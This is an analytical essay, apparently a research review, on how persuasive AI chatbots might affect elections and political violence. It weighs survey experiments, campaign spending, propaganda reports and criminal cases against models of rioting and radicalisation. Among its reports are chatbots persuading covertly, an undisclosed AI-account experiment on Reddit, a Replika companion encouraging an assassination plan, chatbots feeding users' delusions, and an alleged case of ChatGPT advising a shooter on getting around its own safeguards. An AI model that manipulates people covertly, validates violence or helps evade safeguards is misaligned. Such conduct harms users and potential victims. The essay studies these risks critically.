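Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each increased support for a policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people outside the experiment would pay as much attention as the participants did, in which case either method would persuade about one person in 20 for the longer term.

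For the chatbot, the researchers assumed that they would. A conversation cost $2.39 with people from a survey panel, $2.64 with people who answered an advertisement offering $1, and $3.68 with people who answered an advertisement offering no payment. At 20 conversations per persuaded voter, the totals are about $48, $53 and $74 for each voter persuaded.

For the video, the researchers assumed that the effect outside the experiment would be 1% as large, or 0.05 percentage points, so one viewer in 2,000 would change their mind. At 5 cents a view, that is $100 per persuaded voter. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they had asked about YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7 and make the chatbot roughly seven to ten times as expensive as the video.

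Chen and colleagues chose the lowest figure because campaign advertising usually has very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people from the survey panel engaged with it more than people who came from the advertisements. The comparison is still fragile because it applies a severe discount to one method and none to the other.

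Better models have shifted the cost comparison in chatbots' favor. In the 2026 follow-up by Chen, Kalla and Le, with 19,145 participants, seven newer models from four companies outperformed campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If a newer model were twice as persuasive as the one in the cost estimate, a persuaded voter would cost $24 to $37, which is well below $100 but still far above $7.

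Price and low uptake both limit AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes under their 1% assumption, or nearly 300,000 under the median expert's assumption. Either method could decide a close national election, though a transformative effect looks unlikely.

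A company that already has the users avoids these costs. Once it had built a covertly persuasive chatbot, using it on another million people would cost almost nothing. A campaign or a foreign government could get the same advantage only by influencing the company or tampering with its model.

### What monitoring of elections found

The alarm about AI before the 2024 elections turned out to be overblown, as the Reuters Institute argued. By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using AI much more. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports at least $19.7 million spent by late May on advertisements made or enhanced with AI, about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 such advertisements by early September, costing just under $80 million.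 Tadepalli gives a later total of at least $187 million. The real figures are higher, because the project finds these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI.

Tadepalli argues that this spending achieved little, noting that Republicans did about 90% of it and lost badly. He adds that late AI persuasion should have helped them beat their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

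This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. If the advertisements changed minds before the last polls, both those polls and the result would reflect it, so a polling error could only reveal a late swing. Most of the money also went on finished advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Months before the election, PolitiFact reported on AI-generated videos that mocked the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico and found it hard to say how effective such advertisements were.

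The texting chatbots are a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used them to hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used one despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI".

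In the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, Tadepalli reports that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is only about 2 or 3 of every 1,000 voters targeted. Canvassers might still find a chatbot worth using at that rate because texts cost so little, but it would not change opinion across a population.

### State propaganda

Foreign governments can have AI write posts and articles in bulk, so they don't need anyone to agree to a conversation. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's reports on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations and rated each on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, meaning none had gained traction with real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because they weren't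 getting replies from other people.

These reports are decent evidence that making text easier to produce doesn't automatically bring it readers. The scale tracks how far a campaign spread, not whether it persuaded its readers. The reports also cover only the operations that OpenAI caught using its product. A skilled operation is harder to catch, and one that runs a freely available model on its own computers never passes through OpenAI's systems.

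Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by the watchdog group the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that an argument from a no-name account has ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right about individual posts, but hundreds of accounts can make a fringe view look popular, which could affect what people are willing to say in public without changing what they think. This effect is closer to what Schissler describes in Myanmar, and counting changed opinions would not detect it.

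### Influence that people don't notice

The eight-week experiment and the response rates support Simon and Tadepalli's view that attention is the main obstacle. Simon adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder, and Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

Covert influence can work well when people ask for advice and have no strong opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. People were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them. Labelling these books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. When the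 researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its attempts to persuade, fewer than 10% of people detected them.

Choosing a free book matters much less than choosing a government, and few people have firm views beforehand about which book they want. But many voters also know almost nothing about the candidates for a local council or a judgeship. If they ask a chatbot about the candidates, they raise the topic themselves, which removes one possible reason for the weak effect in the eight-week experiment.

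A covert experiment on Reddit shows how long such influence could go unnoticed. In the community r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and say whether anyone's reply has changed it. In the experiment, described in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI-generated accounts joined these debates without disclosing what they were. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that their comments changed minds more often than people's comments did. *How Far Did They Go?*, an analysis of the archived comments, notes that the experiment stopped after an ethical backlash.

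The experiment doesn't refute the point about attention, because everyone who posts in r/ChangeMyView has invited others to argue with them. But the users didn't know that some of their opponents were machines, even in a forum devoted to scrutinising arguments. People elsewhere would probably be no better at detecting them.

Polls wouldn't reveal a small effect either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift between two polls, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each, whereas an ordinary poll has around 1,000. Even if they found the shift, they would have to separate the chatbot's influence from that of the news. Yet in a race between two candidates, moving 1% of voters from one to the other changes the margin by 2 points.

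So the lack of detected influence is fairly good evidence against large effects, but not against small ones. If chatbots were moving whole populations by 10 points on major issues, pollsters would probably have noticed. A 1-point shift could have happened unnoticed several times already. That possibility is no reason to believe it has happened, and anyone who claims it has needs evidence, such as a company's internal records or an audit that asks a chatbot the same political questions every week.

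Tadepalli also limits his argument to AI that communicates information and opinions directly. He sets aside AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations, which matters for the comparison with social media because such a system would already have its audience's attention. The low response rates to chatbots are therefore weak evidence about its influence.

A few people can commit violence without any shift in average opinion. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that extremist groups are using AI to scale up recruitment. A response rate of 1.7% would be disappointing for a congressional candidate, but a recruiter who contacted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies, and might need only one or two of those who replied to act.

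## Case reports of violence linked to generative AI

Case reports start with the few people who committed violence and trace what they had read or typed beforehand. Some concern AI-generated content that circulated around the time of a riot, and others concern one person who talked with a chatbot before an attack.

### The British riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old stabbed three girls to death at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Over the following days, rioters in many towns attacked mosques, immigrants' businesses and asylum seekers' accommodation. *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, is the fullest official account of what spread online.

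Within hours of the Southport stabbings, people posted that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". He was neither, and the name was invented. The investigator Dsouza estimates in *How Platform Design Amplified Misinformation in the Southport Attack Aftermath* that the story was reaching millions of people within about nine hours. The first riot began in Southport the next evening, almost a day after that, so the rumour spread early enough that it could have been a cause. Police said on 30 July that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could reveal about a young suspect awaiting trial. PoliticsHome quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, as saying that "dangerous fictions" about the killer helped to spark the unrest.

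The figures people usually quote don't separate views before the riots from views after they started. False or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August, a period that includes all the main riots. Many of those views may have come from people following violence that had already started. The committee also reports that the false name had a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, a figure that adds up the followers of everyone who posted it. People saw the name 420,000 times, about 1/4,000 of that figure.

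The AI-generated images are harder to date. *The X factor* (Buarque, 2026) covers every post that two verified X accounts made between 4 July and 4 August 2024. One account belonged to a far-right party, and the other was an anonymous "news" account that was among the first to spread falsehoods about the killer. One of the two accounts posted 39 AI-generated images that expressed racist conspiracy theories. Many showed Muslim men as sexual predators waiting for white girls. After the stabbings, the images focused more on white British heroes and invited fantasies of violence against migrants.

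The predator images may therefore have added to hostility before the attack, while the hero images could have encouraged rioters or merely celebrated them. Buarque uses the stabbings, not the first riot, to date the change. The AI posts got nearly three times as many views on average as other content, but their subject could explain this just as well as the use of AI. One had 11 million views, but that figure is from October 2024, two months after the riots.

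The rumour that most plausibly set off the violence was a name and a short story, which anyone could have made up without AI. But the committee found that people did use generative AI in 2024 to spread misleading content and boost posts. Its stronger warning was a prediction that the technology could make the next crisis more dangerous.

### X's ranking during the riots

The false name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches, which is the clearest evidence that software promoted the rumour. TikTok said it removed the suggestion the same evening. In *X's Recommender System Technical Explainer* (2025), Amnesty International analysed X's published ranking code. According to Amnesty International UK, the code gives top priority to posts that start "conversation", even if falsehood or hatred drives it, and gives paying subscribers an extra boost. In the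 two weeks after the stabbings, posts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson received more than 580 million views.

This shows how X was likely to treat an inflammatory post, but not how many people would have seen the rumour in a chronological feed. Buarque found that posts with conspiracy imagery were "amplified" about 30% more than others, but the calculation compared each post's views with its likes, shares and comments. An image that people look at but don't react to would produce the same result in any feed, even a chronological one.

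The committee concluded that there was "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, played a key part in the violence. It also called for more research into how far those algorithms spread harm, so the size of their part was still unknown. Ranking also had no part in the closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp that helped rioters to organise. One witness, from a charity for immigrants, asked whether anyone would have blamed the pigeons if pigeons had carried the messages. (Pigeons, admittedly, don't choose which messages to deliver to the most people.)

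*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes the riots as the result of tensions that built up over a long time before a trigger released them. On that view, years of posts about migrants may have mattered as much as the false name, and reconstructing a single week could not measure their effect.

### Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks he had been exchanging long messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence, and *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) makes this one of the best-documented cases.

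The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea or led him to buy the crossbow. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

The chatbot, Sarai, encouraged Chail, replying "that's very wise" when he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen (The Journal, 2023). Two of the psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but both saw a possible role for the chatbot. One thought that Chail's loneliness and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement, and the other thought that it may have reinforced his intentions. Chail also hoped to be united with Sarai after death, which he described as quite a big motivation.

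But on 11 December the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, and Hilliard accepted his account. The chatbot therefore seems to have strengthened his resolve and later helped to end the attack. Chail also described imaginary figures, present since childhood, who told him he was on the right path, so he would have had a kind of encouragement even without the app.

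### Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors have released thousands of ChatGPT records belonging to Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting. According to WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*, they cover his relationships, school and family as well as the attack. In an exchange reported in WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), he asked what the point of life was when everybody saw him as a bug. The chatbot offered consolation, and he then asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

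Mother Jones (2026) reports that Ikner had also asked what happens to school shooters in court, and that ChatGPT answered his practical question about a gun three minutes before the shooting began. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). According to a lawsuit covered by PBS, OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to step in. In the published exchanges, ChatGPT gives information and misses warning signs but doesn't argue for violence, so this case has little in common with the persuasion experiments.

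On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother, her younger brother and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025 for scenarios involving gun violence. Staff discussed calling the police, but company leaders decided that the risk was not "credible and imminent" and banned the account instead. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting police.

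Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes allegations, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled advice to tell the police. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises two magazine reports, based on unnamed sources, that are more relevant to whether the chatbot contributed to the shooting. According to these reports, ChatGPT called a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and advised her on how to get around its own safeguards. If the chat logs confirm this, ChatGPT gave her both validation and practical help. On 3 December a California judge ordered most of the logs released on 8 December 2026, with the material on weapons and explosives held back.

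Even complete logs would leave the cause uncertain. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment, and police had once removed guns from her home. She was also a heavy user of violent and extremist material elsewhere online, so researchers can't separate the influence of a chatbot from that of social media in her case.

### Information and validation in other cases

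Mother Jones describes several other incidents, in which the evidence ranges from court records to claims that no court has tested.

| Case | What the chatbot reportedly contributed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025: a suicidal veteran blew up a vehicle outside a hotel | Technical information | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had answered him, with public information and warnings |
| Finland, May 2025: a boy stabbed three girls at school | Answers to hundreds of queries over nearly four months | Court documents and police |
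| Connecticut, August 2025: a man killed his mother and himself | Agreement with his delusion that she had tried to poison him | Lawsuit |
| Pittsburgh: a man stalked and threatened 11 women | Justification for his thinking | Court documents |
| Miami: an armed man came close to an attack near the airport, then killed himself | Delusional "missions" and encouragement of suicide | Lawsuit against Google |

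The users in Las Vegas and Finland seem to have wanted information. In the other three cases, the chatbot reportedly agreed with or built on beliefs that were already dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of changing someone's mind. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that chatbots can be "really good at the care and feeding of a delusion". This mechanism seems plausible, and the Windsor transcripts fit it fairly well.

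Lawsuits are weaker evidence than transcripts because lawyers quote the most damaging lines. The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 of the suits were new and concerned Tumbler Ridge alone. New allegations keep appearing, including one in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

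### Selection and base rates

Nearly all these cases came to light because someone attacked or threatened another person, and investigators then read the chats. Nobody reads the chats of similar people who did not attack or threaten anyone, so there is no comparison group. This selection by outcome would make chatbots look dangerous even if they had no effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 person in 100,000 commits a serious attack each year. More than a billion people use AI, so about 10,000 users would commit one each year even if AI had no effect. If a tenth of them told a chatbot about their anger or their plans, there would be 1,000 disturbing logs a year. Far fewer cases are known, but most logs never become public, so the number of known cases is compatible with chatbots causing many attacks, causing none or preventing some.

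A rising number of cases would be just as hard to interpret. Specialists told Mother Jones that threats involving chatbots are increasing. But if the share of people using chatbots grows from 10% to 40%, the number of attackers with a chat history will quadruple even if the amount of violence stays the same. Prevented attacks leave almost no evidence. We know of a possible restraining effect in the Windsor case only because Chail lived to explain why he stopped. Some cases become public before anyone is killed, such as the one in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), but the public heard of that man only because he ended up in court.

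Low base rates also make it hard for companies to act on warnings. Suppose that 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million users are planning an attack, and that software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. It would flag 720 real attackers and about 800,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 flags would be correct. The reviewers of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats did not know which of the flagged users would go on to kill, so the warning was less obvious then than it looks now. Combining a flag with other information greatly improves the odds of identifying a real attacker. Police in British Columbia already knew about the guns and the hospital stays, which OpenAI presumably did not.

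### What a proper study would need

Researchers could start by comparing attackers with people of the same age, sex, area and psychiatric history who had not attacked anyone. Suppose 60 of 200 attackers had discussed violence with a chatbot, compared with 40 of 200 people in the other group. The odds of having had such a discussion would be about 1.7 times as high among attackers ((60/140) / (40/160)). But people who already intend to attack someone have more reason to discuss violence, so the researchers would also need dated messages and evidence of when the intention formed.

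We would learn more from an experiment. Technology companies often test new versions of a product on a random share of users, and some versions of a chatbot agree with angry users more readily than others. Researchers could test whether this difference affects violence by linking the random assignments to later arrests. A trial on political attacks might need nearly eight million people per group, which is more than any university could recruit but only 1% of ChatGPT's users. Chatbot outages might also serve as natural experiments, as Facebook outages did in research on German hate crime.

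To study the British riots, researchers would need to know who saw the false name, where and at what hour, and what a chronological feed would have shown them instead. The platforms hold those records. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to require platforms to share information with independent researchers.

Chat logs are harder to get. Anyone can report a public post, but usually only the AI company can see a private conversation. Even OpenAI can see little of what the more than nine million people with business accounts do on ChatGPT. Police forces and hospitals hold the arrest records and medical histories, and they would have to agree to link them. OpenAI has gone to court to resist a regulator's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A comparison group would require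 the conversations of thousands of troubled people who never hurt anyone and who have a good claim to keep those conversations private.

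## Comparing the two bodies of evidence

Case reports can't establish whether chatbots cause violence, so a prediction has to draw on two kinds of research that weren't designed to be combined. The studies of media and violence count rare acts by a few people in whole towns or countries, while the chatbot experiments measure the average opinion of people who agreed to take part. The table compares typical studies of each kind, with the experiments on social media feeds in between.

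| Study | Treatment | Dose | Population | Outcome | Period or follow-up | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and attacks on refugees, Germany | Access to the platform | Everyday use, interrupted by outages | Everyone in 4,466 municipalities | Recorded attacks | 111 weeks | Spread of existing hostility, coordination |
| VK and hate crime, Russia | Earlier and wider use of VK | Years | Whole cities | Ethnic hate crimes | Years | Coordination among nationalists |
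| Radio RTLM, Rwanda | Reception of the station | Months of broadcasts | 1,065 villages | Prosecutions for genocide | April to July 1994 | Incitement of a core who recruited others |
| Reranked feeds, United States | Choice and order of posts | One week to about four months | Volunteers with a browser extension | Dislike of the other party | Around the end of the treatment | Exposure to hostile posts |
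| Open persuasion by chatbot, Britain | A model that argues for a policy | About nine minutes | Paid volunteers | Agreement with the policy | Minutes, then one month | Many factual claims |
| Petition experiments, Britain | A model that urges people to sign | About seven minutes | Paid volunteers | Signing a real petition | Minutes | Mobilising people who already agreed |
| Covert persuasion by chatbot | A model that argues when a topic comes up | Eight weeks of use | 3,160 participants | Opinion on an economic policy | End of the eight weeks | Occasional arguments in passing |

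The top and bottom rows differ in almost every column. RTLM may have had an effect that no chatbot has had because it was public, because it broadcast for months, or because its listeners were living through a civil war. Comparing it with a nine-minute chatbot conversation about British policy can't show which of these differences mattered.

### From opinion to action

The number of people who commit political violence depends on how many approve of it and how many of those act:

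A = N · p · r

The number of attackers is A = N × p × r, where N is the population, p is the share of people who think such violence is justified, and r is the share of those people who commit it. The formula leaves out the few attackers who have no such beliefs. Studies of violence measure A. Persuasion experiments at best measure something like p, and most measure opinions that have little to do with p.

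Researchers know mainly that r is tiny. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a review of 127 studies by Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs will ever commit radical violence. Another paper from the same group, Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2021), applies this figure even to people who say they are willing to commit it. The 127-study review uses separate pyramids for opinions and actions, because someone near the top of the first can be at the bottom of the second. People who do act on radical beliefs may also do something other than attack, such as spreading propaganda, raising funds or recruiting (*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings*).

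Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people think political violence is justified and 1 in 1,000 of them acts. That makes 50 attackers. If a chatbot persuades another 5,000 people that violence is justified, and they act at the same rate, there will be 5 more attackers, though probably fewer, since new converts are likely to be less committed. If the chatbot instead changes nobody's opinion but doubles the rate at which the original 50,000 act, there will be 50 more.

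The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's opinions and getting them to act call for different methods. Across the 15 versions of the conversation compared in the first experiment, the more people said they had learned from a version, the more it changed their opinions (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect). How much they said they had learned had no clear relationship with how many of them signed (−0.15). In the second experiment, helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 percentage points, while giving them facts about the issue increased it by 16.2.

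That gap is small and concerns signatures rather than assaults. But it suggests that a chatbot that helps a sympathiser make a plan could be more dangerous than one that wins arguments, and most persuasion experiments test only the arguments.

### Exposure to radical material

Some research covers media and support for violence itself. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) combined 49 observational studies and four experiments. General media use was barely correlated with radical attitudes, at 0.01 for watching television and 0.05 for time spent online.

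By contrast, merely seeing radical material online had a correlation of 0.23 with radical behaviour, and seeking it out or engaging with it had a correlation of 0.28. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in radical behaviour between people, but it is as large as the one for low self-control and close to the one for having delinquent friends (0.30).

These figures don't show that the material caused the behaviour, because people who are already radical go looking for it. Wolfowicz and colleagues consider this direction of causation about as likely as the reverse. They also suggest that the internet may mainly confirm the beliefs of people who are already radicalising, making them more likely to act. Self-reports may also inflate the correlations. The correlation between merely seeing the material and violence was 0.32 in studies that asked respondents about their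 own violence, but 0.13 in studies that compared terrorists with other people.

The experiments can test whether exposure causes radical attitudes, but they are few and weak. Across 3,196 people, a single exposure to material that might radicalise them increased radical attitudes by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.19). Most of the material was fairly mild, such as news stories or clips from action films. Only one experiment used real extremist propaganda, a six-minute video by the Islamic State.

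One open conversation with a chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by 0.36 SD, more than four times the effect of static radical material. The difference could come from the medium, since a chatbot can answer objections, or from the subject, since people may give up a view on economic policy more easily than their objection to killing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation was roughly one and a half times as persuasive as a static message. If the same were true of radical material, a conversation meant to radicalise people would move them by about 0.12 SD. This is a guess, but it is probably a better starting estimate than 0.36.

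### Thresholds for joining a riot

The formula for A assumes each attacker decides alone, which is clearly wrong for riots. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which people decide partly based on what others are doing. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

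In a crowd of 100 people, each person might have a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window but nobody would join in, even though a survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

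In general, if x(t) is the share of people rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

A person's threshold is the share of the town that must be rioting before they join. The riot stops growing when the share of people rioting equals the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. If thresholds in a town are normally distributed, with an average of 25% and an SD of 12 percentage points, about 4% of people will riot. If everyone's threshold then falls by 0.034 SD (0.4 of a percentage point), practically everyone joins. In a town with the same average but an SD of 10 points, a fall of 0.034 SD would only raise participation from about 0.8% to 0.9%.

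The first town is an extreme case because its numbers put it right at the tipping point. Real riots also end because police arrive or people get tired. Still, the model explains why average opinion is a poor guide to collective violence. Depending on how thresholds are distributed, the same small shift can have no visible effect in one place and a disastrous one in another. A small shift could also prevent a riot, for example if a chatbot made one early participant hesitate.

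A person's threshold is also distinct from their hatred. A teenager with no strong feelings about refugees might join after three friends do, while a committed racist with a job to lose might wait until 500 people have joined. A chatbot could make the teenager more hostile without changing the teenager's threshold, or lower the racist's threshold by saying that the police won't come.

### How a small shift could affect the extremes

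For people who attack alone, a simpler model shows why small average effects worry some people. Suppose that everyone has some propensity to violence, that it is normally distributed, and that only people more than 4 SD above the average act. That is about 32 people per million. If everyone's propensity rises by d SD, the share who act becomes

1 − Φ(4 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla provides two values for d, namely 0.034 for covert persuasion and 0.36 for one open conversation. The table adds some variations.

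| What changes | People who act, per million |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 |
| Everyone shifts by 0.034 SD | 37 |
| Everyone shifts by 0.12 SD | 52 |
| Everyone shifts by 0.36 SD | 136 |
| Everyone shifts by 0.36 SD, but only 40% of the shift remains | 58 |
| A random 1% of people shift by 0.36 SD | 33 |
| Only the 1 in 1,000 people most prone to violence shift by 0.36 SD | 136 |

In a country of 50 million people, the shift of 0.034 SD would create about 250 more attackers, and the shift of 0.36 SD would create more than 5,000. It would be a serious mistake to quote these numbers as forecasts.

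The main problem is that d comes from opinions about an economic policy. Nobody knows how much a change in such an opinion affects someone's propensity to violence, and for most policies there is presumably no effect. If propensity changed a tenth as much as opinion did, the open conversation would raise the number from 32 to 37 instead of to 136. Even milder hostility doesn't reliably change when policy views do. Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages changed people's attitudes to policies but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how much they respected their political opponents.

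The shifts are not uniform either, and the table's last two rows show how much this matters. If a random 1% of people talk to the chatbot, the number of attackers barely changes. If the chatbot affects only the thousandth of the population most prone to violence, there are as many attackers as if it had affected everyone, because only they are close enough to the line to cross it. The average shift across the population would then be 0.00036 SD, which no experiment could detect. It is just as possible for a chatbot to move the undecided middle a long way without affecting anybody near the extreme.

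The chatbot experiments give some hints about whose beliefs change. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots produced large changes in belief more often when debunking conspiracy theories than when promoting them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots that tried to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but chatbots that tried to strengthen those views had no corresponding effect. If the same were true of extremists, talking to chatbots would reduce the number of attackers. But people with firm views may already have been about as confident as they could get. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots readily strengthened belief among people who were unsure.

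The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, and the table's figure of 58 is based on that share.

Finally, nobody knows the shape of the distribution so far from the average. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one in the middle but has more people at the extremes. If 32 people per million act at the start, a shift of 0.36 SD would raise the number to about 61 under a logistic distribution, compared with 136 under a normal one. Choosing between the two would require good data on the most violent few dozen people in every million, which ordinary surveys don't provide.

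### What a private chatbot shares with social media

A chatbot can change people's beliefs about facts, as social media apparently did by leading more people to think the 2020 American election was stolen. It can also encourage someone already thinking about violence, as a chatbot called "Sarai" did with Jaswant Singh Chail before he went to Windsor Castle. Approving comments on a forum might have had much the same effect on him.

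A chatbot in a private chat cannot show its user that other people are ready to act. Suppose two neighbours would each attack a mosque, but only if the other came too. They will stay at home if neither knows the other is willing, but go if they see each other agree in a public thread. A radio broadcast can have a similar effect, because listeners know that others are hearing it. In a private chat, the user has only the chatbot's word about what anyone else will do. People might believe a chatbot that claimed the whole town was ready, but if nobody turned up, they would quickly find out that the claim was false.

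A private chatbot also doesn't put its users in touch with each other. Helping people find accomplices seems to have been part of how social media increased hate crime in Russia and Germany. A chatbot could help someone write a call to arms, but that person would still have to post it somewhere.

Private conversations with an AI also lack public threats. Schissler argued that Facebook let people in Myanmar see what happened to members of the majority who objected. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who described a similar process in 1969, in which each side of an escalating conflict demands more uniformity from its own members and control passes from conciliatory people to militant ones. These are changes in how a group treats its members, and the group can't see a private conversation.

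A chatbot mostly adds persuasive ability. It answers the user's own objections and never gets tired or annoyed. Its main advantage seems to be that it can produce far more claims than a person in the same time.

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it. Chen and colleagues found no such difference in their political experiment, so the effect may be limited to subjects that people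 don't care much about.

Trust could make this worse. People whom Costello and colleagues' chatbots misled about conspiracy theories later trusted AI more than did those whose beliefs the chatbots had corrected, and they found the model more informative and collaborative. A friend who spread such stories might eventually get a reputation for it, but these participants rated the chatbot more highly for agreeing that there was a conspiracy.

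### Whether the findings carry over

People who expect persuasive AI to cause violence can point out that, in both bodies of research, the effects on behaviour were strongest where people were already sympathetic. Social media feeds and conversations with AI may therefore turn sympathy into action in much the same way.

Someone convinced in a private chat still has a phone, group chats and neighbours, which can provide the features a chatbot lacks. If a chatbot radicalised a few people like the extremists who seem to have recruited others after listening to RTLM, those people could supply the coordination and the threats themselves. An experiment that measures only the person who had the conversation would miss these later effects on others.

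Sceptics can reply that the research on violence gives persuasion a fairly small role. Germany's law on hateful posts and the spread of Facebook both seem to have changed behaviour without changing the attitudes that researchers measured. If platforms contribute to violence mostly by connecting people and showing them what others will tolerate, AI's skill at argument would do little to increase it. The effect of 0.08 SD for radical material also suggests that people are much harder to move on violence than on policy.

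Tadepalli's objection that the experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" applies well to predictions about whole populations, but less well to predictions about extremists. Someone who spends every evening telling a chatbot about a grievance gives it far more attention than any paid participant did, and may also trust it more.

On balance, the sceptics have the better argument about mass violence. A population that turns on a minority usually has leaders, organisations and public signs that attacks will go unpunished, and a private chatbot provides none of these. The case for concern is stronger for individuals and small groups who are already close to acting, because they might need only a little encouragement or help with a plan. But the effect sizes can't be applied even to them, because an average of 0.36 SD among people discussing economic policy is almost no guide to how a conversation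 would affect a man who has already bought a crossbow.

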